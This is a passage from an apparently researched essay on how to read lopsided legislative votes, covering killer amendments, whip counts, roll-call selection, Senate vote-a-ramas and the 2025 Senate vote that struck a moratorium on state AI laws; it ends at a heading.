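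Earlier researchers had identified three likely cases, including the Powell amendment, and in 2003 Jeffery Jenkins and Michael Munger added two from Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. All five concerned race, an issue that constituents followed closely and understood easily. In one of the new cases, a bill to fund the College of William and Mary, members voted on the original text two months after an amendment had killed it. That vote provided direct evidence about the unamended bill, evidence that is missing in the Powell case.

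Finocchiaro and Jenkins then searched all House roll calls from 1953 to 2004. Members defeated 134 measures on final passage, and had amended only 26 of those in an earlier roll call. The researchers used NOMINATE to check whether the amendment had split the House along different lines from the bill, as a killer amendment should. Only the Powell amendment clearly met all their statistical criteria. After looking at the history of seven other possible cases, they concluded that five amendments in total were probably killers, four of them new to the literature.

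Two of the amendments they rejected are especially relevant to lopsided votes. One, from 1979 or 1980, changed the date and slightly reduced the amount in a bill to raise the debt limit. The other, from 1991 or 1992, gave states three years to opt out of a banking reform that let banks open branches across state lines. The House adopted both amendments almost unanimously and then defeated both bills. Near-unanimous support for an amendment can therefore reveal almost nothing about support for the bill itself.

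Killer amendments could matter more than this short list suggests, because leaders may keep a bill off the floor when they expect one, and searches of recorded votes would miss those cases. Strategic voting can also work in the opposite direction, with opponents of a bill supporting an amendment they dislike to make the bill unacceptable to moderates, much as opponents of any suspension of state AI laws vote to keep it at ten years in the earlier hypothetical example. Poole and Rosenthal looked for alliances of this kind between the two ends of the scale and found little evidence that they were frequent.

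### How common strategic voting is

The four kinds of comparison all suggest that, in ordinary votes, members rarely vote against the policy they prefer in order to influence a later vote, even when an opponent has designed an amendment to force that choice. They also suggest that members often vote with an audience in mind. Even the tactic that Spenkuch describes depends on an audience, because a senator who wants the bill to pass gains from voting no only if the no vote itself benefits them.

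The evidence for position-taking is less direct than the evidence against strategic voting. Gray and Jenkins infer position-taking from members' similar behaviour on bills that had a chance of becoming law and bills that had none, but sincere members might behave the same way. Tests for strategic voting can also miss strategic behaviour, because members who foresee a killer amendment can settle the matter before any roll call, and the recorded votes will then look sincere.

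Given these findings, dozens of senators probably did not vote to strike the AI clause in July 2025 as a ploy to get a better version later. It is much more plausible that some of them took a safe position on a question that was already settled, and might vote differently if the result depended on them.

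## Unrecorded decisions, whip counts and surveys

Almost all the evidence so far comes from votes that members chose to record, and whoever requests a roll call has a reason to do so. Members also reveal their views by answering their party's private polls, filling in questionnaires and cosponsoring one another's bills. Outsiders see some of this evidence before a vote and some only decades later.

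### Who asks for a roll call

*Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994* (Clinton and Lapinski, 2008) reports that about 86 per cent of the laws Congress passed in that period had no roll call of any kind in either chamber. Many of those laws were trivial, but nearly a quarter of the 500 most notable ones had no roll call in the House. The laws without one include the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which still governs American trade unions, and the 1970 act that created the passenger railway Amtrak.

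How much members agreed on a law does not explain whether it got a roll call. In 1933 the House recorded a vote of 383 to 3 on a law to help homeowners with their mortgages, but recorded none on the Securities Act, which began federal regulation of share sales. Laws that benefit particular places or groups were the least likely to have a recorded vote, and 98 per cent of them had none. Members can claim credit for such laws without a roll call, and vote-trading deals may be easier to hold together when nobody has to defend a vote for someone else's project.

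Since the 1930s, the House has been about six percentage points more likely to record a final vote on a notable law in the second session of a Congress, which runs up to the election, than in the first. Clinton and Lapinski suggest, somewhat speculatively, that members use roll calls to position themselves for elections when credit is hard to claim. Their data cover only bills that became law and cannot show how members split on unrecorded decisions.

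The minority party in the House usually loses and controls little of the agenda, but it can still demand recorded votes and has its own reasons to do so. Egar (2015), in *Obstruction, Opposition, and Partisan Conflict*, searched the Congressional Record to find who requested each of 10,108 House roll calls between 1995 and 2010.

| | Minority party asked | Majority party asked |
|---|---|---|
| Roll calls | 5,830 | 4,278 |
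| Share in which most Democrats opposed most Republicans | 72% | 29% |
| Distance between the party medians on a NOMINATE scale, 2003–04 | 1.47 | 0.85 |

Egar argues that the minority wants to put vulnerable opponents on record and to make Congress look partisan, which tends to hurt the majority at the next election. The figures fit that argument, but they would look similar if the minority asked for a roll call whenever it was losing. Either way, estimates of how far apart the parties are depend partly on who asked for the roll calls.

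The roll calls that majority members requested are more relevant to lopsided votes. On about seven in ten of them, most Democrats and most Republicans voted the same way, so majority members often requested recorded votes on questions where the parties agreed.

Other legislatures also choose which votes to record. Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues (2020), in *Roll-Call Vote Selection*, read the rules of 145 chambers in 105 countries. Roll calls were the only way of voting in 12 per cent of them, and in 72 per cent the standard method was something else, such as a show of hands. Poole and Rosenthal accepted that recorded votes could be a biased sample but called the problem "empirically irrelevant" for Congress, because its roll calls cover a wide range of questions.

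Ainsley and colleagues tested that defence with a model in which members ask for roll calls in order to take positions. They chose its other assumptions to give the recorded votes the best chance of being representative, but the simulated records still gave poor estimates of ideal points and party unity. The size of the error depended on the share of all votes that members recorded, so even a chamber with thousands of roll calls can have a misleading record. Carrubba, Gabel and Hug, in *Legislative voting behavior, seen and unseen*, add that the choice to call the roll may depend on what researchers want to measure. For example, if leaders ask for a roll call only when they know their members will hold together, the record will exaggerate party unity.

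A demand for a roll call on a settled question suggests that someone cares more about recording names than about the result, since a voice vote would adopt the same amendment in seconds. The winners may want credit at home or a tally that will impress the other chamber, and the losers may want to embarrass colleagues. In the Senate, five losers are too few to force a roll call, so some of the winners must have supported the demand, though such support is routine.

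Such a demand is therefore a sign of position-taking, which makes the tally weaker evidence of what members think of the policy itself. The Congressional Record shows who made the demand, usually by the next day, but there is no record of how individual members voted by voice.

### What members tell their whips

Whips are the party officials who count and round up votes. Before an important vote they poll their own members in private, and these counts are closer than roll calls to how members would vote without pressure. For *Growing the Vote*, Evans (2011) collected about 30,000 pages of records from the papers of former House leaders, covering the majority party from 1955 to 2002.

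A count usually begins when the majority leader asks the whip for one. Each of the whip's deputies contacts an assigned group of members and lists them as yes, leaning yes, undecided, leaning no, no, or not answering. Leaders then decide whom to lobby, what to change in the bill and whether to hold the vote. Evans explains in his online archive, *Whip Counts*, that counts usually take place within days or hours of the decision.

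Leaders do not run whip counts on questions they are sure to win or lose. Evans linked almost 80 per cent of more than 1,000 questions with whip counts to a House roll call, and in most of those roll calls each side had at least 10 per cent of the vote. Whip counts therefore cover few lopsided votes. They are most useful for showing what members thought when the result was still in doubt.

On questions that ended in a party-line vote, the majority's leaders usually began well short of the 218 votes that make a majority of the full House:

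| Period | Yes and leaning yes in the majority party, plus minority members who later voted with it | Short of 218 by |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–72 | 181 | 37 |
| 1973–82 | 192 | 26 |
| 1983–94 | 208 | 10 |
| 1997–2002 | 194 | 24 |

On average, leaders found enough extra votes in their own party to close the gap in every period, though only barely in the first. Most of these votes came from members who had not said no. Between 1955 and 1972, about 56 per cent of members answered yes, 12 per cent answered no, 13 per cent were undecided, and nearly 16 per cent gave some other reply or none.

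Members who give a firm answer to a whip count and then vote differently mostly move towards their party leaders' position. Burden and Frisby (2004), in *Preferences, Partisanship, and Whip Activity in the U.S. House of Representatives*, compared House Democrats' stated intentions in 16 counts from 1971–72 with their votes, and most of those who switched moved towards the leaders' position. Evans found the same pattern over a much longer period.

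Some members told the whips that they preferred to vote no but would vote yes "if needed". These answers record the vote options that King and Zeckhauser could only infer from winning margins. Evans found 94 clear cases in the completed counts, more than two-thirds of them among Republicans between 1997 and 2002. On 23 questions in those years, five or more Republicans made the promise, and on several, more than a dozen did. The true number is probably much higher, because most such promises come too late for the whips to record. The member answers no until the last minute and switches only when the leaders explain that the vote may be decisive.

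Evans also describes release. Once leaders have 218 votes, they often have reason to let members with hostile districts vote against the party.

Members might lie to their whips, for instance by exaggerating their doubts to extract a favour. Evans thinks this is rare, because members deal with the same leaders year after year and the leaders know their districts well. He also argues that a member who will vote yes only in return for a concession has, in effect, told the whips their position. The strongest evidence that members answer honestly is that leaders rely on the answers when deciding what to do. Members can still avoid answering. In the 1960s the whips for Texas and some other southern states passed on only totals, with no names. Former Speaker Jim Wright recalled that these members did not want President Lyndon Johnson to find out who was wavering and lobby them in person.

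Researchers can also use whip counts to separate a member's preferences from the effect of party discipline. Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2018), in *Unbundling Polarization*, used 340 counts from 1977 to 1986 and could match 238 of them to a later House vote. On bills proposed by the majority party, on average, about 160 members sided with its leaders at the count and 218 did so on the floor. Evans's figures suggest that many of those 58 extra votes probably came from undecided members rather than from opponents who changed their minds.

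Their method depends on comparing the two stages. Between the count and the roll call, members learn new things about a bill, and that news should be as likely to move them one way as the other. If members move systematically towards their leaders over many bills, the size of the movement measures the leaders' influence. For a Democrat with ideal point θ whose party wants a yes on a bill that moves policy to the left, the model gives

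P(yes at the count) = Φ(m − θ) and P(yes on the floor) = Φ((m − θ + y)/√2),

where m is the midpoint between the bill and current policy, and y is the most that the whips can move a member. The √2 appears because members have by then received two rounds of random news. The formulas take m to be the same at both stages, although the full model lets it shift.

Suppose y is 0.6. A wavering member with m − θ at −0.5 has a 36 per cent chance of voting yes without the whips and a 53 per cent chance with them. For a member with m − θ at 2, the whips raise the chance only from 92 to 97 per cent. Pressure changes few votes when almost everyone already leans the same way. Unlike Snyder and Groseclose, Canen and colleagues do not assume that leaders leave some votes alone. Their model also lets leaders choose what reaches the floor, and that choice affects which votes end up lopsided.

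They estimate that party discipline accounted for 34 per cent of the polarisation in House voting in 1979–80 and 44 per cent in 1985–86. They put the distance between the parties' median members at about 60 per cent of what NOMINATE shows. They also estimate that without discipline, bills such as President Reagan's tax cut of 1981 would have failed or lost a lot of support. If members did exaggerate their doubts at the count, these figures overstate the leaders' influence. A later study, *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization* (Canen, Kendall and Trebbi, 2020), extends the analysis to 1927–2018 and attributes about 65 per cent of the polarisation in 2018 to discipline.

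Forecasters almost never see a whip count in time to use it. The records Evans collected become available when former leaders give their papers to libraries, and the latest are from 2002. Counts do sometimes leak, as in 2009, when liberal Democrats gave journalists the results of a count on a government-run health insurance plan, which caused an uproar in their caucus. Leaders' actions are easier to observe. House Democratic leaders polled their members in 1966 and again in 1967 on a bill to widen picketing rights at building sites, found too little support and never brought it to the floor. A leader who drops a bill or rewrites it just before a vote has probably seen a discouraging count. For the AI clause, the nearest substitute for a count is press coverage of senators' positions before the 99 to 1 vote.

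### Questionnaires, cosponsors and campaign records

Candidates for Congress sometimes state their policy views before they have cast any votes there. In 2001 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, James Snyder and Charles Stewart estimated ideal points from the National Political Awareness Test, a questionnaire that the voter-information group Project Vote Smart sent to candidates. Party leaders may have influenced a member's votes, but they have less influence over questionnaire answers. If members who gave similar answers vote differently by party, that is better evidence of party influence than the roll calls alone.

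A forecaster can read candidates' questionnaire answers long before a vote. But candidates know that voters and opponents will read them too, so the answers show the positions candidates want to be seen taking. Candidates can also refuse to answer, and a general questionnaire is unlikely to ask about something as specific as preemption of state AI laws.

Members cosponsor a colleague's bill by adding their names to it, which shows support for bills that may never reach the floor. The political scientist Laurel Harbridge, whose 2015 work Egar describes, found that Democrats and Republicans kept cosponsoring bills together at a steady rate while their votes grew more partisan. This suggests that leaders were keeping bipartisan bills off the floor. The lists of cosponsors are public as soon as members sign, so a forecaster can check whether any of the senators who voted to strike a clause have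 cosponsored a bill with a similar one. But signing takes little effort, and a member may sign to please a colleague or a lobby, expecting the bill not to advance.

Floor speeches appear just as quickly, and Ramey used party leaders' speeches to work out which votes mattered to them. A rank-and-file member's speech is most useful if given before it is clear who will win, because the member cannot yet be following the majority.

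Different sources of data on legislators' preferences often disagree. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) compares three measures of House candidates' positions: NOMINATE scores from roll calls, scores based on their campaign donors, and scores based on the policies on their campaign websites. All three separate Democrats from Republicans, but they agree much less within a party. Among Democrats, the correlation between donation scores and NOMINATE was only 0.017.

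Their method combines the measures into one "consensus" ideal point. It calculates the distance between every pair of candidates on each measure, then looks for the single set of positions that best reproduces all those distances, stretching or shrinking each measure's scale to fit. If roll calls put two candidates close together and donations put them far apart, the method tends to place them somewhere in between. Because it can handle missing scores, Meisels and colleagues could include anyone with at least two of the three, even challengers who had never voted in Congress. This gave them 5,389 estimates for the elections from 2016 to 2024.

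They then tested how well ideal points predict disloyalty, meaning votes against a member's own party. Members who were more moderate by either NOMINATE or the consensus score were more disloyal, but the link was stronger with NOMINATE, especially among Republicans. This comparison unfairly favors NOMINATE, which uses the same votes that define disloyalty. Among Democrats, donation scores showed no link with disloyalty.

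For a vote on AI, a consensus score is a useful check on a member's general position, and a forecaster can calculate it before the vote. But it only places the member on a left-right scale. When the sources disagree within a party, the combined score can hide the disagreement that matters, such as when a Republican's donors want preemption but the member's website defends states' rights.

### Agreement in the Council of the European Union

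In the Council of the European Union, national ministers adopt EU laws, usually together with the European Parliament. On most subjects, a law needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Ministers can therefore be outvoted, but most decisions pass with no recorded opposition, even when some ministers dislike them.

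For her 2013 article *The Silence of Ministers*, the political scientist Stéphanie Novak interviewed people who took part in these negotiations. She concluded that ministers in the minority keep quiet largely to avoid blame. A minister who votes no and loses makes the defeat public, and the press and parliament at home may ask why the government failed to protect the national interest. By joining the majority, the minister can present the law as an acceptable compromise.

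This is almost the opposite of the advice senior members of Congress give new colleagues, to "always vote for the losing side". A member of Congress is one of hundreds, and voters judge how the member voted, whereas a minister is the country's only negotiator, so voters are more likely to judge the result. So the same wish to avoid blame can lead members of Congress to dissent and ministers to vote unanimously.

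Governments often reveal their objections before the vote, in press interviews, national parliamentary debates and leaked negotiating papers. When a law passes, some attach written statements to the minutes explaining their objections. Accounts of who gave way, and why, tend to come years later from interviews like Novak's. A unanimous Council vote, including the one that approved the EU's AI Act in 2024, shows that no government thought it worthwhile to oppose the law openly. The statements and earlier negotiating positions are a better guide than the vote to which governments would later support weakening the law.

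## The record of near-unanimous vote-a-rama amendments

A forecaster can also look at what followed earlier lopsided votes in Congress. The closest comparisons for the vote on the AI clause are other amendments that senators adopted almost unanimously during a vote-a-rama. What happened to them depended largely on what they amended.

### How a vote-a-rama starts

The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 provides for two kinds of measure that senators cannot filibuster, so a simple majority of the Senate can pass them. A budget resolution sets targets for spending, revenue and debt, and can instruct committees to write a reconciliation bill, which changes the law to meet those targets. A reconciliation bill can change taxes, the debt limit and mandatory spending, which pays for programmes such as Medicare without an annual vote (American Hospital Association, *Fact Sheet*, 2025).

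Instead of cloture, time limits end debate, after 50 hours for a budget resolution and 20 for a reconciliation bill. These limits apply to debate but not to consideration (Brookings 2017), so senators can keep offering amendments after the time runs out. By convention, each side then gets 30 seconds to speak on each amendment before a ten-minute vote. This continues until senators have no more amendments to offer or agree to stop.

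On most bills, the majority leader can keep unwelcome amendments off the floor. During a vote-a-rama, any senator can force a vote on an amendment, although the Budget Act still restricts what amendments may contain, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Resolutions* (2016) explains.

The strictest of these restrictions is the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, which keeps non-budget matters out of reconciliation bills. A provision breaks the rule if, for example, it has no effect on spending or revenue, or has one that is merely incidental to a change in policy. Any senator can object to such a provision. The presiding officer rules on the objection, usually following the parliamentarian's advice, and it takes 60 votes to keep a provision that fails the test. Sponsors who want to use reconciliation to regulate something therefore have to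 tie the regulation to spending or revenue, as the sponsors of the AI clause did.

Senators can also undo an amendment they have adopted. Near the end of a vote-a-rama, the majority leader can offer a "wraparound" amendment that replaces the text of the measure, including any changes senators have made. The wraparound needs only a simple majority, so members of the majority party can vote for a popular amendment and then help remove it.

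The last votes on the August 2022 reconciliation bill show the same thing on a smaller scale. According to the U.S. Senate's roll-call list, senators voted 57 to 43 for an amendment by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, to cut taxes on small businesses and cover the cost by extending a limit on the deduction for state and local taxes. On the next vote, the Senate replaced that extension with a different tax provision, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking a 50 to 50 tie. At least seven senators must have voted for both amendments.

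### Amendments that can become law and amendments that cannot

A budget resolution never goes to the president, so no amendment to one can become law. News From The States describes these amendments as having "lots of messaging in them". Many create a "deficit-neutral reserve fund", which contains no money. It lets the chair of the Budget Committee adjust the resolution's totals if Congress later passes a bill on the subject that does not add to the deficit. Voting for a reserve fund does not commit a senator to vote for that bill.

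An amendment to a reconciliation bill has a good chance of becoming law within months if it survives to the final text. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* counts 29 reconciliation bills that Congress has considered since 1980. Of these, 24 became law, presidents vetoed four, and one did not pass the Senate. The 24 became law an average of 148 days after Congress adopted the budget resolution behind them, with a range of 28 to 385 days.

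The Senate's table *"Vote-aramas" 1977-present* lists every measure that senators voted on at least 15 times in one day. This includes a few ordinary bills, such as the immigration bill of June 2007. The figures below for 2006 to 2009 come from this table and exclude those bills. The rest come from the Senate's roll-call lists, its record of weekend sessions, the law firm Brownstein's newsletter *Senate Concludes Vote-a-Rama* and the Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026).

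| Date | Measure | Recorded votes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2006 | Budget resolution | 20 |
| 23 March 2007 | Budget resolution | 16 |
| 19 July 2007 | Reconciliation bill on student aid | 19 |
| 13 March 2008 | Budget resolution | 44 |
| 2 April 2009 | Budget resolution | 27 |
| 21–23 March 2013 | Budget resolution | 48 |
| 6–7 August 2022 | Reconciliation bill | 37 |
| 20–21 February 2025 | Budget resolution | 25, on amendments only |
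| 4–5 April 2025 | Budget resolution | 22 |
| 22–23 April 2026 | Budget resolution | 16 amendments considered |

The political scientist Frances Lee explains in *Insecure Majorities* (2016) why senators spend whole nights on amendments that cannot become law. She argues that since about 1980 each party has had a real chance of winning control of Congress at the next election, which gives both more reason to hold votes that make the other party look bad and less reason to help it pass laws. In April 2026, for example, Democrats planned to force Republicans into awkward votes on the cost of living (Bloomberg Government, *Democrats Plan Affordability Blitz During Budget Vote-a-Rama*, 2026).

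A messaging amendment works best when the other party votes against it. If that party votes yes instead, the tally is nearly unanimous but has little to do with how much anyone wants the policy.

Near-unanimous adoptions have probably become rarer, because the majority party now votes down almost everything. In March 2013 senators adopted 14 of the 42 amendments that came to a recorded vote. They adopted two of 25 in February 2025, one of 20 in April 2025, and one of the 16 they considered in April 2026. When the Senate now adopts an amendment by 99 to 1, the majority's leaders have almost certainly decided not to oppose it.

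### A small reference class

The fairest way to judge these votes is to set a rule in advance and count every case that meets it. The rule here is to count each budget resolution amendment that passed on a recorded vote with at least 90 per cent of senators in favour, and check whether its policy became law. The U.S. Senate's lists include four such amendments for March 2013 and none for April 2025.

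| Amendment, March 2013 | Vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Medicare's guaranteed benefits and reject the House plan for vouchers | 96–3 | The benefits stayed, which needed no new law |
| Tax relief for low- and middle-income families | 99–0 | Too vague to match with any particular law |
| End the funding advantage of banks with more than $500 billion in assets | 99–0 | The sponsor, David Vitter, helped introduce a bill the next month, but it never reached a vote |
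| Bar funding for an air-defence system, MEADS | 94–5 | A spending bill that the Senate had passed three days earlier kept that year's money |

None of the four led directly to a law. The resolution died after the House and Senate failed to agree on a final version, according to LegiScan's *US SCR8*. These cases are only illustrations, because two sessions are too few to give a base rate. A longer list would have the same problem as the second row, since nobody can say what would count as enacting "tax relief". The recorded votes also cover only some of the amendments. The National Law Review's *Vote-a-Rama Ends with Passage of Senate FY 2014 Budget Resolution* (2013) reports that senators considered more than 100, so they must have settled over half without recording names.

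The Medicare vote shows how little can be learned from a tally of 96 to 3. Earlier that day, Patty Murray, the Democrat who chaired the Budget Committee, had offered the House Republicans' whole budget as an amendment so that Republicans would have to vote on it. It included the voucher plan and got 40 votes. Two roll calls later, 96 senators voted to protect Medicare from that plan. At least 36 senators must have voted for both. They may have liked the rest of the House budget, thought "voucher" was an unfair description of the plan, or not wanted to be on record against Medicare.

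The wording and the sponsor also matter. In April 2025 the Senate voted on another reserve fund to protect Medicare, this time along with Medicaid, sponsored by the Alaska Republican Dan Sullivan. It passed 51 to 48. Opinion about protecting Medicare had surely not changed that much in 12 years. Democrats were offering their own Medicaid amendments that night and did not want to help Republicans look protective of the program.

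### Voting unanimously about the police

In February 2021, senators voted 100 to 0 for a reserve fund "relating to funding the police", as ProPublica's *Senate Vote 35* shows. In August, Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, proposed a reserve fund for reducing federal money to places that "defund the police". The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2021) lists the vote as 99 to 0.

Tuberville meant the amendment to hurt Democrats. The Independent reported that its language was not binding and that he told the Senate a vote against it was a vote against the police. Democrats voted for it. News 12 New Jersey's *Sen. Booker sees GOP police defund measure as gift to Democrats* reports that Cory Booker of New Jersey called it "a gift" that would let his party dispose of a false accusation.

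The resolution led to the reconciliation bill of August 2022, which became the Inflation Reduction Act and does not cut funding to cities that reduce their police budgets. The vote was good evidence that no senator wanted to defend defunding the police, but almost no evidence that 99 senators wanted to penalise cities. A forecaster could have seen this at the time, since the Democrats explained on the floor why they were voting yes.

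### The "Cadillac" tax

The Affordable Care Act included a tax on expensive employer health plans, commonly called the Cadillac tax, that was due to start in 2018. On 3 December 2015 the Senate voted 90 to 10 for an amendment by Dean Heller, a Nevada Republican, to a reconciliation bill repealing much of the act. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2015) gives the amendment's purpose as striking "the reinstatement of the tax". The text Heller was amending already suspended the tax and would have brought it back later, so senators were choosing between a temporary repeal and a permanent one.

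Senators knew that President Obama would veto the bill. It passed 52 to 47, so at least 37 of the 90 who voted to repeal the tax then voted against the bill containing the repeal. According to National Journal (2015), Republican leaders allowed the amendment because they wanted the votes of Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Marco Rubio, who were reluctant to pass what they saw as an incomplete repeal.

All of this suggests that senators risked little in the 90 to 10 vote, and Obama did veto the bill. But the support for repeal was real. According to the Congressional Record, Heller said on the floor a few days after the vote that the Senate had sent "a clear message", and he and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, promised to pursue repeal through must-pass legislation. Congress postponed the tax to 2020 in a year-end spending law that month, and later postponed it again.

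The obstacle to repeal was the lost revenue. The tax was supposed to raise about $90 billion over ten years, and Congress had not agreed on how to replace it, The Washington Times (2015) reported. The White House also defended the tax as a check on overly generous plans. A postponement cost much less than a repeal and gave employers most of what they wanted. Heller tried again in July 2017, according to The Nevada Independent's *Senate to vote on Heller-sponsored amendment to repeal Cadillac tax*, but the health bill he was amending failed that week. Congress repealed the tax in another spending law in December 2019, four years after the vote and before the tax had ever taken effect.

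A forecaster could have correctly predicted from the 90 votes that the tax would never start, but a prediction of repeal within a year would have been wrong.

### Two votes below the line

Two of the 2013 amendments received less than 90 per cent of the vote, and their sponsors made more progress than the sponsors of the four that exceeded it. In one, Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, proposed repealing the Affordable Care Act's tax on medical devices. It passed by 79 to 20. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 47* shows that Republicans supported it by 45 to 0 and Democrats by 33 to 19.

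Six months later, House Republicans attached the same repeal, along with a one-year delay of much of the health law, to a bill to keep the government open. All 54 members of the Senate Democratic caucus, including those who had supported Hatch's amendment, voted to reject the package. Congress suspended the tax starting in 2016 and repealed it in the December 2019 spending law that also ended the Cadillac tax, nearly seven years after Hatch's vote.

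Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican, sponsored an amendment supporting a law to let states collect sales tax from online retailers based elsewhere. It passed 75 to 24, although the Senate's list describes it only as "of a perfecting nature". This test vote was a good guide to the Senate's later votes. Vote Smart (2013) lists a 63 to 30 vote in April to end debate on a bill with the same aim, the Marketplace Fairness Act, and a 69 to 27 vote to pass it in May. The House never voted on the bill. States got the power in 2018, when the Supreme Court overturned its earlier rule against such taxes.

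In both cases the Senate majority was sincere enough to form again. Obstacles outside the Senate vote delayed or stopped the policy. In one case Democrats would not accept a bill, and in the other House leaders did not want to act.

### The same margins on a bill that had to pass

On 22 December 2022 the Senate considered amendments to a bill to fund the government, outside any vote-a-rama on the budget. The U.S. Senate's list shows four that passed with more than 90 per cent of those voting:

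- compensation for victims of state-sponsored terrorism, 93 to 4
- workplace protections for breastfeeding mothers, 92 to 5
- money for a health programme for people harmed by the World Trade Center attacks, 90 to 6
- an amendment by Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, 88 to 8, on fees for reviewing company mergers.

President Biden signed the bill a week later with all four amendments in it. The margins are close to those of March 2013, but these amendments changed a bill that Congress was about to pass, and their sponsors had written full legal text. Senators also added them by agreement in the final hours of a Congress, so leaders had probably chosen amendments that would not endanger the bill. The choice of bill to amend explains much of the difference, and the leaders' selection of amendments explains some of the rest.

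### Two lopsided votes outside the budget process

On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, about the climate treaty that governments were to conclude in Kyoto that December. It said the United States should not sign an agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also committing developing countries to limits over the same period, or one that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, and senators who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry of Massachusetts, voted for it.

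The Kyoto treaty set binding limits only for developed countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The 95 to 0 vote was a good forecast for two reasons. The resolution described the unacceptable treaty in advance, so the later question was almost the same as the one senators had answered. Ratification also needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents would have been enough to defeat the treaty, and it would have failed even if more than half of the 95 had been posturing.

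A later vote suggests that many senators had meant what the resolution said about developing countries. In September 2022 the Senate considered an amendment to an international agreement on refrigerant gases, which contribute to global warming. Senators first voted 96 to 0 to insist that China should not count as a developing country, then approved the amendment 69 to 27.

The vote on President Obama's budget was far less informative. On 25 May 2011 the Senate voted 97 to 0 against taking up the budget he had proposed that February. Republicans had arranged the vote, and Democrats said that a deficit plan he announced in April had replaced the budget. Republicans did the same in 2015 with an amendment that got one vote. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 85* lists the amendment's official purpose as "to raise taxes and spending" by enacting that year's Obama budget.

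Democrats who voted no in 2011 did not have to give up anything in the budget, and parts of it remained party policy. One of its main proposals was to let tax cuts for the highest earners expire. On 1 January 2013 the Senate voted 89 to 8 for a law that did this for couples with taxable income above $450,000, rather than the $250,000 Obama had wanted, and made the tax cuts permanent for almost everyone else.

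## The 99 to 1 Senate vote on state AI laws and what followed

The Senate struck the AI clause from a reconciliation bill that President Trump signed three days later, so states kept the power to enforce their own AI laws. Supporters of preemption have tried again several times since, and the outcomes of those attempts are the best evidence of what the 99 senators meant by their votes.

### A clause in the House package

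The idea of a moratorium on state AI laws was about a year old when it reached Congress. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces it to a May 2024 blog post for R Street, in which the policy analyst Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium". In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force suggested pairing preemption with a strong federal standard. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte of California, told a conference two months later, "We can't preempt something with nothing".

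The clause that House Republicans put in their budget package in the spring of 2025 would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws on AI for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. Congress has overridden state rules before, such as those on trucking in 1994 and food labels in 1990, but in those cases it wrote national rules to replace them. Several companies had asked for something closer to that pattern. In submissions to the White House earlier in the year, OpenAI asked for a voluntary national framework and Google for a unified one for the most advanced models. The trade group TechNet did propose a moratorium, but only until national standards were ready.

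The House passed the package on 22 May 2025 by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said she had not noticed the AI clause, according to MeriTalk. She threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the clause still included. Her yes vote in May therefore doesn't show what she thought about preemption.

Even with a margin that thin, a lone holdout would have had a hard time. Jason Van Beek told Obsolete that Greene would face "unbelievable pressure" if she were the only obstacle to the president's main bill. Van Beek, a former Senate aide, lobbied against the clause for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group.

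### Tying the clause to broadband money

A ban on state laws alone would have broken the Byrd rule, so Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal money. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas, would receive another $500 million. A state that took any of the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

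Many insiders, including Vice President JD Vance and the Texas Republican John Cornyn, still expected the Senate parliamentarian to reject the clause, but she accepted it in late June. She reopened the question a few days later. The sponsors then made clear that a state would risk its share of the program's existing $42.5 billion only if it accepted some of the new $500 million.

The rewrite got the clause past the Byrd rule but also gave opponents a better argument. Groups warned that states could lose the full $42 billion, and Axios concluded that tying the pause to broadband "backfired". The money mattered most to rural states with small budgets, many of them Republican. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts, but according to Obsolete, Montana's BEAD allocation equals 22 per cent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 per cent for New York's.

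Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the clause, according to Inside Privacy. These were the people at home whose opinions mattered most to many Republican senators.

### Counting to 51

Republicans held 53 seats, and Democrats and the two independents who sit with them held 47. If all 47 voted to strike the clause, four Republicans would be enough to make 51. The Texas Tribune (2025) named four on 27 June (Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson), and there were more by the time of the vote.

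| Republican senator | Public sign of opposition before the roll call |
|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee | Wrote to Majority Leader John Thune against the clause |
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Signed Blackburn's letter |
| Rand Paul, Kentucky | Opposed the clause from early on |
| Ron Johnson, Wisconsin | Opposed the clause from early on |
| Jerry Moran, Kansas | Reporters expected a vote against |
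| Susan Collins, Maine | Helped to offer the amendment to strike |
| Lisa Murkowski, Alaska | Cosponsored the amendment to strike |
| Kevin Cramer, North Dakota, and Rick Scott, Florida | Voiced concerns |

Obsolete reported Cramer's and Scott's concerns, and News From The States reported the expectation about Moran. The Congressional Record lists Murkowski as a cosponsor, and Inside Privacy lists Collins among the senators who offered the amendment.

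No party whip has published a count from that week, so this list is the nearest substitute. It suggests that if every senator had followed their earlier position, the Senate would have struck the clause by about 54 to 46, or 56 to 44 if Cramer and Scott had joined. In the actual vote, 52 Republicans voted to strike it. Seven of them had shown their opposition beforehand and two more had voiced doubts. The votes that need explaining are those of the other 43, who made no public objection in any of these accounts, though some may have objected privately.

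### The five-year deal

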